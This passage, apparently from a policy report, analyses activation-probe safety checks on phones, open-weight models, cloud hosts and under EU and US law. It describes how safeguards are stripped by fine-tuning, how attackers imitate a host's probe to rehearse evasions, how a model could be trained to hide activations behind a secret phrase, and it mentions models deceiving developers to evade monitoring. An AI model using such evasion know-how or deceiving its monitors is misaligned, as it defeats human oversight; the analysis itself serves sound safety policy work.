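2. The device runs F. Its protected hardware guards the run and aborts it if anything interferes.
3. If F finishes, the hardware signs a statement that ties together the challenge, F's code, its input and its output.
4. The device returns the output and the signed proof. The verifier accepts the output only if the signature is valid and everything in the statement matches what it expects.

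In VECODI, a program reads an image from a camera and classifies it. The program runs in ordinary memory, and the protected hardware stops the rest of the system from accessing that memory. This keeps the large and possibly faulty inference code out of the most trusted part of the chip, which needs only 1,523 lines of code instead of the 34,865 it would need if it also contained the inference code.

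The verifier never needs the image, because F collects it internally and the proof covers only the result. For an internal-state check, F could contain a language model and a probe, and its signed output could be just the probe's result. A verifier could then confirm that the check ran without reading the user's prompt or the reply.

#### Overhead and scale

Kiri and colleagues tested VECODI on a board with 256 KB of working memory, with 64 KB of it reserved for protected software. The model was a small ResNet image classifier of about 76 KB. One classification took 1,161 milliseconds, 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) more than on the same board without VECODI's isolation. This comparison leaves out the 230 milliseconds needed to sign the proof, because the baseline system would also have to sign its results. Compared with a device that signs nothing, the overhead is about 20%.

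The board blocked every attack the researchers tried, including attempts to read the protected memory and to reuse an old request, but they tested each type of attack only once. They also excluded physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply to cause errors. Physical attacks matter for phones because the person most likely to attack a phone's safety check has physical access to it.

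Apple's two current on-device language models have 3 billion and 20 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the smaller model would take up 1.5 GB, about 20,000 times as much as the ResNet, and the larger would take up 10 GB. Apple keeps most of the larger model in flash storage and activates only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time.

Another obstacle is that VECODI disables interrupts while F runs, so the processor can't break off to handle anything else. This is acceptable for a sensor that is busy for about a second, but a phone that did the same while generating a long reply wouldn't respond to the touchscreen or incoming calls. Kiri and colleagues suggest an extension that would allow interrupts, but they haven't built it. Their work supports the basic design of a protected check on hostile software, but it doesn't show whether a phone could run a language model that way.

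### Why attestation can't make an offline device report

Attestation gives an outside party leverage when the device relies on a service that party controls. Google offers developers a hybrid system that can send a request to a larger cloud model when Gemini Nano isn't available. Developers can use Google's Play Integrity service to check the app and device, and refuse cloud requests from phones that fail.

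A local model doesn't need permission to run, because the phone already has the weights and the software. If the phone never connects, nobody receives a report from it, so a regulator couldn't tell whether someone has removed the check or the phone is just not being used.

A device could save its proofs and send them later. VECODI includes a counter in each proof and never accepts the same number twice, so an unbroken series of proofs from 1 to 500 would show that no completed run in that range is missing. But the owner could withhold every proof after number 500, or never send any.

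A device maker could put more pressure on owners by limiting how long the model works without a connection. VECODI already lets a model's provider authorise a fixed number of runs, after which the device needs a new signed permission. Kiri and colleagues intended this to stop people from reconstructing the model through unlimited queries. A phone maker could use the same mechanism to make the built-in model stop working after, say, 1,000 replies until the phone connects and attests to its software.

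This would defeat much of the purpose of an on-device model. One of the developers who complained about Apple's guardrails was working on an assistant for campers, who may have no signal for days. The limit also doesn't affect other models the user has installed.

### The same request on three machines

Suppose a law requires software to run a probe on every reply from a certain language model with 3 billion weights, and to stop the reply if the probe detects help with malware. A user with no network connection asks the model to write ransomware.

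On a **stock phone**, the model is part of the operating system, and the law can require the phone's maker to include the probe. An auditor can inspect the signed system release, then buy phones in a shop and try test prompts on them. In one respect, this is easier than auditing a closed API. The API's provider could treat test accounts differently, but an offline phone can't receive instructions from its maker about the current user. The auditor should still test several languages and regions, since the guardrails depend on locale, according to the reply in Apple's forum. If the probe works, the phone refuses to write the ransomware, and only the user knows about it.

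On a **phone under its owner's full control**, the owner has replaced the system software and left out the probe. The maker met its obligation when it sold the phone, and only the owner could now be required to run the check. The law could require makers to sell phones with hardware that won't decrypt the built-in model under unapproved software, so the owner would have to find another model. If the phone later connects to a service that requires attestation, the service can detect that the software isn't approved. It can't infer that the owner wanted ransomware, because people also modify phones for harmless reasons, such as removing unwanted apps.

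On a desktop computer, the user downloads the model as a file. The law could require distributors of popular programs for running models to include the probe by default, but the user can choose a program without it. An outsider can't even tell that a model is running.

| Machine | Who could be obliged | What an outsider could confirm | What remains unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phone | The maker of the operating system | That the release contains a working probe, and, once online, that the phone runs this release | The request, the score and the refusal |
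| Phone under its owner's control | The maker, for the phone as sold; afterwards the owner | Once online, that the phone runs unapproved software | Whether the probe still runs, and all use of the model |
| Desktop with a downloaded model | The user; distributors of software, for its default settings | What a program contains when its distributor releases it | Which program and model the user runs, and everything they do with it |

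Apple's built-in model may not be much help with ransomware. In the 2025 talk, Apple told developers that the 3-billion-parameter model wasn't optimised for code and that they should avoid using it to write code. A desktop with enough memory can run much larger models, so a law that covers only the phone maker would leave the more dangerous requests unchecked.

An app on the stock phone could also include its own model. The system's probe wouldn't monitor that model's activations, so the law would have to apply to the app's developer instead.

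### Privacy and alarms that stay on the device

People use on-device models partly because their text stays on the device. A requirement to report alarms would take away that privacy, mostly from innocent users. If 100 million phones each handle ten prompts a day, a check that wrongly flags 0.05% of them would produce 500,000 false alarms every day. Some would concern very private matters. In the forum thread about Apple's guardrails, a developer describes testing an app on a personal journal and getting an error because an entry discussed a violent crime against a friend. With mandatory reporting, a reviewer could have read that entry.

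A check can avoid this by acting only on the device. The probe computes its score, the software blocks the reply if necessary, and neither keeps a record. This works offline and would fit AICore, which Google says does not store inputs or outputs after processing them.

A log of alarms kept on the phone could still expose private information. Chung and Badhe argue that local processing doesn't guarantee privacy, and they treat facts that a system infers about a user as sensitive data in their own right. An entry reading "weapons, 11.14 p.m." reveals something even without the text that triggered the alarm. A partner who shares the unlocked phone, a repair technician or an employer who manages the device might see it. If a maker needs a log at all, the owner should be able to read and delete it.

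A regulator can't count alarms that stay on the user's device, measure how often they are wrong in everyday use, or find out which new attacks people are trying. Nobody reviews suspicious exchanges or closes an account after repeated attempts to create ransomware, so an attacker can privately try one wording after another until one gets past the probe. A limit on the number of runs, like VECODI's, would slow the attacker down, but it would also affect ordinary users.

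Makers could collect some information without collecting text. For phones and computers managed centrally by an organisation, Chung and Badhe propose minimal event records, grouped by AI function, policy and software release. A phone maker could ask volunteers to share daily alarm counts in a similar form, with random noise added to protect individuals' privacy. If the count tripled after an update, the maker would know to check the threshold.

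Few volunteers are likely to be planning an attack, so their counts would be a poor guide to misuse. A regulator would get a better measure of how many harmful requests the probe catches by running its own test prompts on shop-bought phones after each release.

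## Checks on open-weight models after release

A desktop user who downloads a model can run it with a program that contains no probe, and any company that builds a product on open weights can also leave the probe out. This matters more as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays that short, skills that closed providers guard with probes today could be available without a probe within a year.

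### Why a published probe binds nobody

Suppose a developer publishes a probe together with a model. The download contains one file with the model's weights and another with the probe's weights, its threshold and the number of the layer it reads. To use the probe, the operator has to install extra code that copies the activations from that layer, computes the score and stops the reply if the score is too high. An operator with no special skill can skip this work and run the same model without the check by loading only the first file.

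Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially disable external safety tools. The UK AI Security Institute makes the same point about all add-on safeguards, including tools that monitor a model's "internal cognition", in its August 2025 post *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Such tools still help operators who want them. They can prevent accidents, stop some unsophisticated misuse and give other developers a safeguard to build into their products. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA already publish separate safety models alongside their main ones.

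A developer could use the licence to require every operator to run the probe. It could then sue operators who didn't, but only if it could find out who they were. According to Tse and colleagues, licence restrictions on use also don't reliably survive when people modify a model and upload their own version.

A developer could also build a probe into the model itself. A linear probe does the same calculation as a single artificial neuron, so the developer could add such a neuron to one of the layers and train the later layers to refuse whenever it gives a high score. Every copy of the weights would then include the check. But the check would consist of a few thousand numbers in a file that the user can edit, and further training could change what it does. As with refusal training, the developer would still need a way to stop people who hold the weights from removing the safeguard.

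### Released copies can't be recalled or repaired

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI controlled the servers, so it was able to restore the previous version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have removed its own download page, but existing copies would have kept working.

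Faulty probes are also hard to replace in open-weight models after release. If someone finds a wording that gets past a probe, a closed provider can replace the probe for all customers the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better probe, but only operators who already wanted one will install it.

The UK AI Security Institute notes that withdrawing a model from download can still slow its spread, and that developers can make a harmful model obsolete sooner by releasing a safer replacement. The replacement should appeal most to people who simply want a good model, because those who value the old one for its lack of safeguards have good reason to keep it.

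### Making safeguards hard to train away

Tamper-resistant training tries to build safeguards that survive when somebody else trains the model further. In one common approach, the developer plays the attacker:

1. The developer copies the model and trains the copy to comply with harmful requests.
2. The developer measures how harmful the copy has become.
3. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, with a penalty for any loss of ordinary ability.
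4. The developer repeats this with other simulated attacks.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

H(A(θ)) + λ · U(θ)

Here A(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack, H for the harmfulness of the attacked model, and U for the original model's errors on ordinary tasks. The constant λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. A is the weak point because the developer can simulate only some of the ways people might modify the model. Casper and colleagues point out that each of these methods trains against a narrow class of attacks.

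#### The TamperBench results

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison. It covers 21 open-weight models, each modified in nine ways, from ordinary customisation to deliberate attempts to remove the model's refusals. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers complied with harmful requests and were specific and convincing. All 21 models, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack.

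The limit on lost ability makes this result more meaningful, because without it some of the modified models agreed to everything but may have become too incompetent to help anyone do harm. However, the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tests measured refusals. A monitor built into the weights could be edited too, so it may do no better.

#### How much effort removal takes

Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (updates of the weights). Casper and colleagues looked at tests by researchers who hadn't designed the defence and found that the best methods lasted only several hundred steps. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

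The UK AI Security Institute found that people could undo current tamper-resistant fine-tuning in minutes with dozens of training examples. This is consistent with a limit of several hundred steps, because an attacker can reuse the same examples. Better defences might not make attacks much slower or more expensive, since Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

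Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to remove them themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can do it once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. If removal costs $50 and 10,000 people download the modified model, the cost is half a cent per user. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of published text models have been further trained specifically to disable their safeguards.

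Developers seldom report trying to prevent this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded language model families from 2025 and found no mention of tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had a published test of what happens when someone trains the model for harmful purposes. The other developers may have done such work without reporting it. On current evidence, tamper resistance can delay the removal of a safeguard, but it can't keep a runtime check in place.

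### Weights that need a key

A developer could also publish weights that don't work properly without a secret key, and give the key only to operators who agree to run a check. Some locking methods cover the whole model, and others cover only particular capabilities.

#### Locking the whole model

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) defines a key as a list of positions in the model and the correct weight at each one:

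κ = {(i, θ_i) for every i in S}

S is a small set of weights that strongly affect the model's behaviour. The developer changes these weights so much that the model becomes useless, then publishes it. An operator with the key restores the correct values. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a more familiar method for distributing closed-weight models, in which the developer encrypts the weight file and authorised users decrypt it with ordinary software.

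Both methods control who can start the model, but they don't ensure that the probe runs with it. Whoever controls the machine can copy the unlocked weights and run them without the probe, as they can with encrypted weights on a phone.

*LLA* (2025) moves the key into the chip. The developer adjusts the weights to match a secret reordering of some intermediate values, and the model gives good results only on an AI chip that holds the correct key. In principle, such a chip could use its key only while an approved probe is running, as a phone's protected hardware could. Casper and colleagues doubt that such hardware would be practical for most developers and expect it to help only in niche applications. They also point out that a model isn't open-weight in the usual sense if it runs only on approved hardware. Tse and colleagues add that no one has demonstrated weight encryption or key management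 on AI chips at the scale of a frontier model.

#### Locking a capability

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, lock only some of what a model can do. Anyone can run their Tiered Language Models as published, and a key rearranges about 5% of the weights to unlock more capabilities. The key contains no weights, only instructions on which parts to swap, such as an attention head in one layer with a head in another. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that combine information from different tokens.)

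Swapping parts of a normal model would ruin it, so the developer has to plan for the key from the beginning:

1. The developer trains the model on public data in both arrangements. The movable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, which pushes the public one to rely on the other 95%.
2. The developer then freezes that 95% and trains the movable weights on private data, again in the keyed arrangement. A penalty applies whenever the public version's predictions change.

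El Feghali and colleagues tested this on models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. After training on 400 invented biographies, the smaller model recalled every fact with the key and none without it. The larger model learned Spanish only in its keyed arrangement. In an instruction-following test, its win rate rose from about 50% to over 85% with the key and fell to about 15% without it. Running the keyed arrangement in only one training step in 20 kept the first stage's overhead to about 5%.

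A developer could tie a check to a dangerous capability by locking that capability in the published weights and giving the key only to hosts that run an approved probe. Everyone else could use the public version unmonitored, but without the locked capability. A regulator would have a short list of key holders to inspect.

The idea is a long way from practical use. The larger test model has about one-fortieth as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model. The tests used Spanish and invented biographies as stand-ins for sensitive knowledge, because models this small can't do anything dangerous enough to test. El Feghali and colleagues report that the lock resists attempts to extract the capability through further training and still works if part of the key leaks. Other defences have done much worse in outsiders' tests than in their designers' own, so a drafter should wait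 for independent results. If the whole key leaked, the developer couldn't change the lock on copies already downloaded.

#### Keeping some layers on a server

Casper and colleagues also discuss split deployment, in which the user's machine runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The two exchange intermediate results for every token. The developer could run a probe on the activations it receives, and the user couldn't get a reply without sending them. But like hardware locking, split deployment gives up most of what people want from open weights. The constant communication also slows the model down, and the user can't work offline. In studies of small models, attackers easily reconstructed the withheld part when it was small. It is still unclear how well such attacks would work against a large language model.

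### Businesses that monitor their own models

Many operators don't want to remove a check. A bank, for example, doesn't want its AI agent to place the wrong trade or email the wrong client. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it can read the activations and train its own probes, which it couldn't do as a customer of a closed API.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried this at Barclays, the British bank. They built probes for two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, to predict what an agent should do next:

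1. Before each of the agent's steps, the software averages the activations over the last 32 tokens. It does this at six layers of GPT-OSS and four of Gemma.
2. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Liu used to record features, converts the averages into a list of features.
3. One linear probe predicts whether the step needs a tool, such as a search for market data. Another predicts whether the tool action is low, medium or high risk.
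4. In the proposed system, a monitor then allows the action, sends it to a person for review or blocks it.

Tatsat and Shater trained the probes on recorded agent tasks published by NVIDIA. The correct next step in each recording showed whether the agent needed a tool. Keywords determined the risk level, which was low for looking something up, medium for writing a file, and high for sending an email, changing a password or running a system command. They also tested probes on the raw activations, without the autoencoder.

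| Accuracy on held-out steps | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, probe on features | 75.3% | 71.4% |
| Tool needed, probe on raw activations | 81.8% | 81.0% |
| Risk level, probe on features | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Risk level, probe on raw activations | 94.0% | 96.3% |
| Risk level, always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |

The first probe did clearly better than guessing, which would have been right about half the time because about half the steps needed a tool. With GPT-OSS, the version that uses features flagged 74% of the steps that needed a tool and 23% of those that didn't.

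The risk probe scored 90.3%, only slightly better than the 88.8% a program would have scored by always answering "low". Nearly nine in ten tool actions were low risk, so the counts for high-risk actions are more informative. The probe on GPT-OSS's features caught 49 of 69 high-risk actions and raised 20 false alarms among 918 other actions. The probe on raw activations, tested on a slightly different set of cases, caught 64 of 83 and raised 8 false alarms among 881.

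Tatsat and Shater prefer the less accurate version because staff can look up which features caused an alarm. For Gemma, most of the top risk features concern passwords and logins, which would help an investigator. The list for GPT-OSS includes password generation but also "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would be hard to explain to an auditor.

A business may also not need a probe for this purpose. The software that connects an agent to its tools receives every requested call before executing it. Since keywords determined the risk levels, that software could reproduce them by applying the same keywords to the request, without reading any activations. The probe is more useful when the agent fails to call a tool it needs, because there is no request to inspect. In a replay of 760 tasks, GPT-OSS skipped the tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three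 quarters of these omissions.

The probes did worse on a different benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where Tatsat and Shater used them without retraining or new thresholds. The risk probes on features agreed with the assigned risk level in only 46.6% of cases for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. In one share-trading example, the probe rated every step as high risk, including a request to look up account information. The tool-need probe reached 87.7% agreement on GPT-OSS, but a program that always answered "yes" would have done about as well, because the error rates reported for both models imply that about 88% of the steps needed a tool.

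A business that hosts its own open-weight model can train a probe on its own tasks and set the threshold for its own tools. It can also keep the same version of the model indefinitely, whereas a closed provider may change the model behind an API and leave a monitor out of date. These are good reasons to use open weights for sensitive work. A regulator can count on such businesses to look for accidents that would cost them money, but a company that wants to misuse a model won't install a probe that would detect it.

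### Commercial hosts and cloud providers

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, either by sending prompts to a company that runs the model on its servers or by renting a machine to run it on. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining places to identify users and monitor use once the weights are public. The requirements a law can place on these companies depend on who controls the software that runs the model.

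| Service | Who controls the software? | Can the company read activations? | Duty it could meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| API for a model the host offers | The host | Yes | Meet a detection standard, as a closed-API provider would |
| API for a model the customer has modified | Usually the host | Yes, but the probe needs a new test | Test the probe on the modified model or use another check |
| Rented machine | The customer | Not in normal operation | Identify the customer, keep rental records and respond to reports of misuse |

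#### When the host serves the model

Because a host performs the forward pass, the rules for closed APIs can apply to it with few changes.

Outsiders can verify a host's safety checks on an open-weight model more easily than a closed provider's, because anyone can obtain the weights. An auditor with access to the host's probe could send test prompts, run the published model on the same text and recompute the probe's scores. With a closed model, the auditor would need the provider's help to do this.

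Attackers benefit from public weights too. They can run the model on their own hardware, study its activations and train a probe to imitate the host's. They can then practise against the imitation as often as they like without triggering an alarm or losing an account. A host should therefore expect its probe to be weaker against determined attackers than a similar probe on a closed model, and should test it against people who have the weights.

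#### When the customer rents a machine

A cloud provider that only rents out machines knows who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long, and how much data enters and leaves. A long rental of many AI chips may suggest that the customer is running a large model, but it doesn't show whether the model is writing malware or summarising medical records.

The cloud provider could try to read an ordinary machine's memory, but it would have to find the activations inside software it didn't install, and it would see everything else the customer was doing. Customers can also rent machines with protected hardware, whose memory the provider can't read. This hardware could help a host prove it ran a probe, but it can also prevent the cloud provider from running one on a customer's model.

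A law could require cloud providers to rent AI chips only with approved software that includes a probe. This would turn machine rental into a hosting service and affect customers who use the chips for weather forecasts or drug research. Checking customers' identities and keeping rental records would interfere less, and the records could help investigators after an attack.

Often one company owns the machines and another sells the service. A start-up may rent chips from a large cloud provider, install an open-weight model and offer an API to the public. The start-up performs the forward pass and can run the probe, so the duty to run it should fall on the start-up. A law that applies to whoever owns the machines would instead cover the cloud provider, which can't see the activations.

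#### Modified models

Hosts often let customers upload models they have trained further, or small sets of added weights to use with a standard model. As with fine-tuned closed models, each version needs its own probe test. A host that tests 2,000 customer models on 1,000 harmless prompts each has to process 2 million prompts, plus the harmful prompts in each test. A large company could manage that, but a start-up might not be able to.

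The host must also know which probe to start from, and a customer may not say where a model came from. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can determine, with little computation, whether two models have independent origins. A host could compare each upload with only the few dozen base models for which it has probes, whereas comparing every model on a platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. The tests work poorly on models made by merging several others. For those, and for models of unknown origin, the host could use a text filter until it has a tested probe.

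Retesting is reliable only if the customer isn't trying to defeat the probe. A hostile customer could train a model so that harmful requests no longer produce the activations the probe detects. The host's test prompts might reveal this, unless the customer limits the change to prompts that contain a secret phrase. A host can reduce the risk by also reading the text of exchanges and by applying stricter rules to uploaded models than to those it selected itself.

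#### Users who move elsewhere

Customers who dislike a host's check can use the same model through another host, perhaps in a country that doesn't require the check. The UK AI Security Institute ran its cyber tests of open-weight models without using the developers' own services, so the developers' control over their APIs would not have affected those tests.

People are unlikely to leave mainly because of cost. The institute estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developer's advertised price. If monitoring added 20%, roughly OpenAI's estimate for its own system, that would be another 24 cents. People are more likely to leave because the check blocks their requests or because they don't want a company to examine their text.

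Moving to private hardware is easy with smaller models and harder with large ones. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of Gemma 3 27B need about 13.5 GB, which fits in the memory of a good gaming computer. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 GB, or at least seven NVIDIA H100 chips with 80 GB each, just to hold the weights. A duty on hosts should therefore reach a larger share of the people who use the biggest models, but it would still miss well-funded groups that can buy or rent the chips.

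The share of open-weight use that such a duty would cover is hard to estimate. Neither Casper and colleagues nor Tse and colleagues give a figure for how much passes through commercial hosts. Download counts can't supply one, because a host may download a model once and serve a million people, while an automated system may download it every night and never run it. Hosts could report how many tokens they process for each model, but nobody would know how many more people process on their own machines. A drafter can reasonably require hosts to run checks, since hosts are able to comply and auditors can inspect them, but shouldn't assume that this covers most open-weight use.

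## What present law requires and whom it binds

Neither the EU's AI Act nor Illinois's new AI safety law requires anyone to monitor a model's activations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety* (2026) reports that the Illinois law largely tracks earlier ones in California and New York. The duties it lists are to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports, report critical incidents and register with the state. None of these mentions activations, which suggests that the California and New York laws don't require monitoring them either, but the wording of those statutes would be stronger evidence than a law firm's list.

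A broader duty can still make a check necessary in practice. In the EU, the developer of a very capable model has to keep the model's risks acceptable, which may be impossible without monitoring it as it runs. In Illinois, a large developer will have to keep the promises in its published framework, and these may include using a probe.

### The EU's duties on the most capable models

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other equally capable models. The rules bind the model's provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Offering the model through an API, as a download or built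 into an app counts as placing it on the market. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice were drafted on the assumption that they would bind only about 5 to 15 companies.

These providers have to test their models, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from a model's development, sale or use (wording as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*). This last duty is the one that could require a runtime check.

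Article 55 covers risks from use, so a provider that serves its own model can't ignore what happens at runtime. Ansari objects that laws with compute thresholds attach no obligation to inference, but this is true only in the sense that training computation, not usage, triggers a company's duties. The gap is that a company running somebody else's model has no duty under Article 55.

#### The open-source exemption

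Publishing the weights doesn't release a developer from Article 55. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. According to the FAQ, such providers also don't need to appoint a representative in the EU if they are based outside it. To qualify, a provider has to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

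The exemption makes little difference to runtime checks, because a provider whose model has no systemic risk has no duty to mitigate such risk, whether the model is open or closed.

### What the Code of Practice counts as a safeguard

Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary, or by proving that some other approach is adequate. The Code's safety chapter gives eight examples of mitigations:

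- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering the model's inputs or outputs
- training the model to refuse
- opening access in stages
- giving other companies safety tools
- techniques that provide quantitative safety guarantees
- techniques for making groups of AI agents safe
- other emerging methods, such as defences against a model that subverts its safeguards

A probe would fit under the last of these and perhaps the second, but a provider could also satisfy the second with a text filter.

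Activations come up only in an appendix on testing. Under it, evaluation teams, including independent outside ones, should have access to a model's activations "as appropriate". They could use this access to test a probe before release, but the appendix doesn't require the provider to keep reading activations afterwards.

The chapter's rules on monitoring after release come closer to requiring internal-state checks. One suggested method is to monitor relevant aspects of a model that outsiders can't see, such as hidden written reasoning in closed models. Activations also fit that description. But this monitoring is meant to gather information about risks, so a provider could do it without ever blocking a reply.

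#### Whether a provider could be expected to have a probe

The Code requires mitigations to be "appropriate", which will often mean at least state of the art. Its glossary defines the state of the art as going beyond the practices that providers already accept. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described internal-state checks on their own models, so a regulator could argue that an API provider without one falls short of the state of the art.

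The provider would have a good reply if its text-based system caught as many attacks at lower cost, because the Code treats cheaper methods with equal or better safety results as advances. In effect, the provider can choose its method if it can prove that safety is at least as good.

#### Robustness and the release strategy

The Code also requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Providers must judge robustness "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy".

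The developer of an open-weight model could argue from this that the Code doesn't expect a check on downloaded copies, because nobody can enforce one there. But other parts of the chapter support a stricter reading. Its list of risk sources includes vulnerability to the removal of guardrails. Providers have to test whether people can deactivate their safeguards, leave a safety margin for that possibility, and release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable.

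On the stricter reading, a probe that ships with the weights should count for almost nothing. The developer doesn't have to run checks on other people's machines, but it must show that the model is safe enough without them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reads the Code similarly, saying that it encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to downstream users because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release.

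#### What the provider has to disclose

Providers that follow the Code send the EU's AI Office a Model Report, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The report has to describe every safety mitigation and its limitations, and explain how the mitigations differ between versions of the model. If a provider switches off a probe for security professionals, the report should therefore cover that version too. The AI Office receives the full report, redacted only where national security law requires it, and the public gets at most a summary.

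Suppose a provider justifies a model's release partly by reporting that a probe catches 95% of requests for help with weapons, then turns off the probe for one large customer. The justification no longer holds for that customer's version, and the provider arguably has to reassess the risk and update the report before making the change. If it doesn't, it has departed from the Code and may have breached Article 55. A provider that never relied on a probe has not breached either one if its text filters are good enough.

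An accidental probe failure may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Reports on serious incidents must cover any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, but the analysis of safeguards can come later.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through fines. Since then it has also been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

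According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. API access alone wouldn't show whether a probe ran on a particular customer's request, so the experts would also need the provider's records. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models under draft* reported that draft procedural rules would have let the Commission inspect the hosting infrastructure as well as the weights and source code.

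Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to add mitigations if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power to request mitigations is the most likely way for an EU authority to require activation monitoring by name. For example, if the experts found that a provider's text filters missed too many attacks, the Commission could ask the provider to add a probe.

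The Commission can send these requests only to the model's provider, so it can't use them to make a hosting company monitor a model that another company developed. A recall also wouldn't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### American state laws and the White House accord

The state laws depend much more on what developers choose to promise. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

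| Instrument | Who is bound | What they must disclose or have audited | Could a missing check breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | Safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports; no independent audit | Probably, if it contradicts the published framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the most capable models | Much the same as California; no independent audit | Probably, if it contradicts the published framework |
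| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties require revenue above $500 million | Similar documents, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Yes, from 2028, if the framework promises the check |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Internal controls and an external auditor | No legal breach, because the accord is voluntary |

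#### Illinois and the duty to keep promises

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act doesn't specify which safeguards the framework must contain.

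A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. If a developer promises in its framework to run activation classifiers on every request, exempting a customer would breach the act. If it promises only "appropriate monitoring", a breach would be very hard to prove. The act therefore gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks.

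Developers can also change their promises. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could stop using a probe almost a month before telling the public.

The incident-reporting rule has a similar weakness. One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. A developer without an internal-state check is less likely to detect the deception, so weaker monitoring can mean fewer reports.

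The act also covers fewer harms than existing probes do. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert help from a model counts only if it concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The act therefore covers the risk that Anthropic's weapons classifiers address, but most of the requests for cyberattack help that Google's probes detect appear to fall outside it. The EU's Code does cover those requests, because its list of systemic risks includes making it easier for people to carry out cyberattacks.

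#### What the Illinois audit adds

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting safety processes to showing that they work as intended.

How much an audit reveals about a probe will depend on the auditor, because the act doesn't require auditors to sample individual exchanges. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and what methods and information the auditor used. One auditor might read the company's policies and interview staff, another might open 300 randomly chosen records, and both could reach the same conclusion. A developer that chose to skip the probe for 0.01% of its traffic might also argue that it had still substantially complied.

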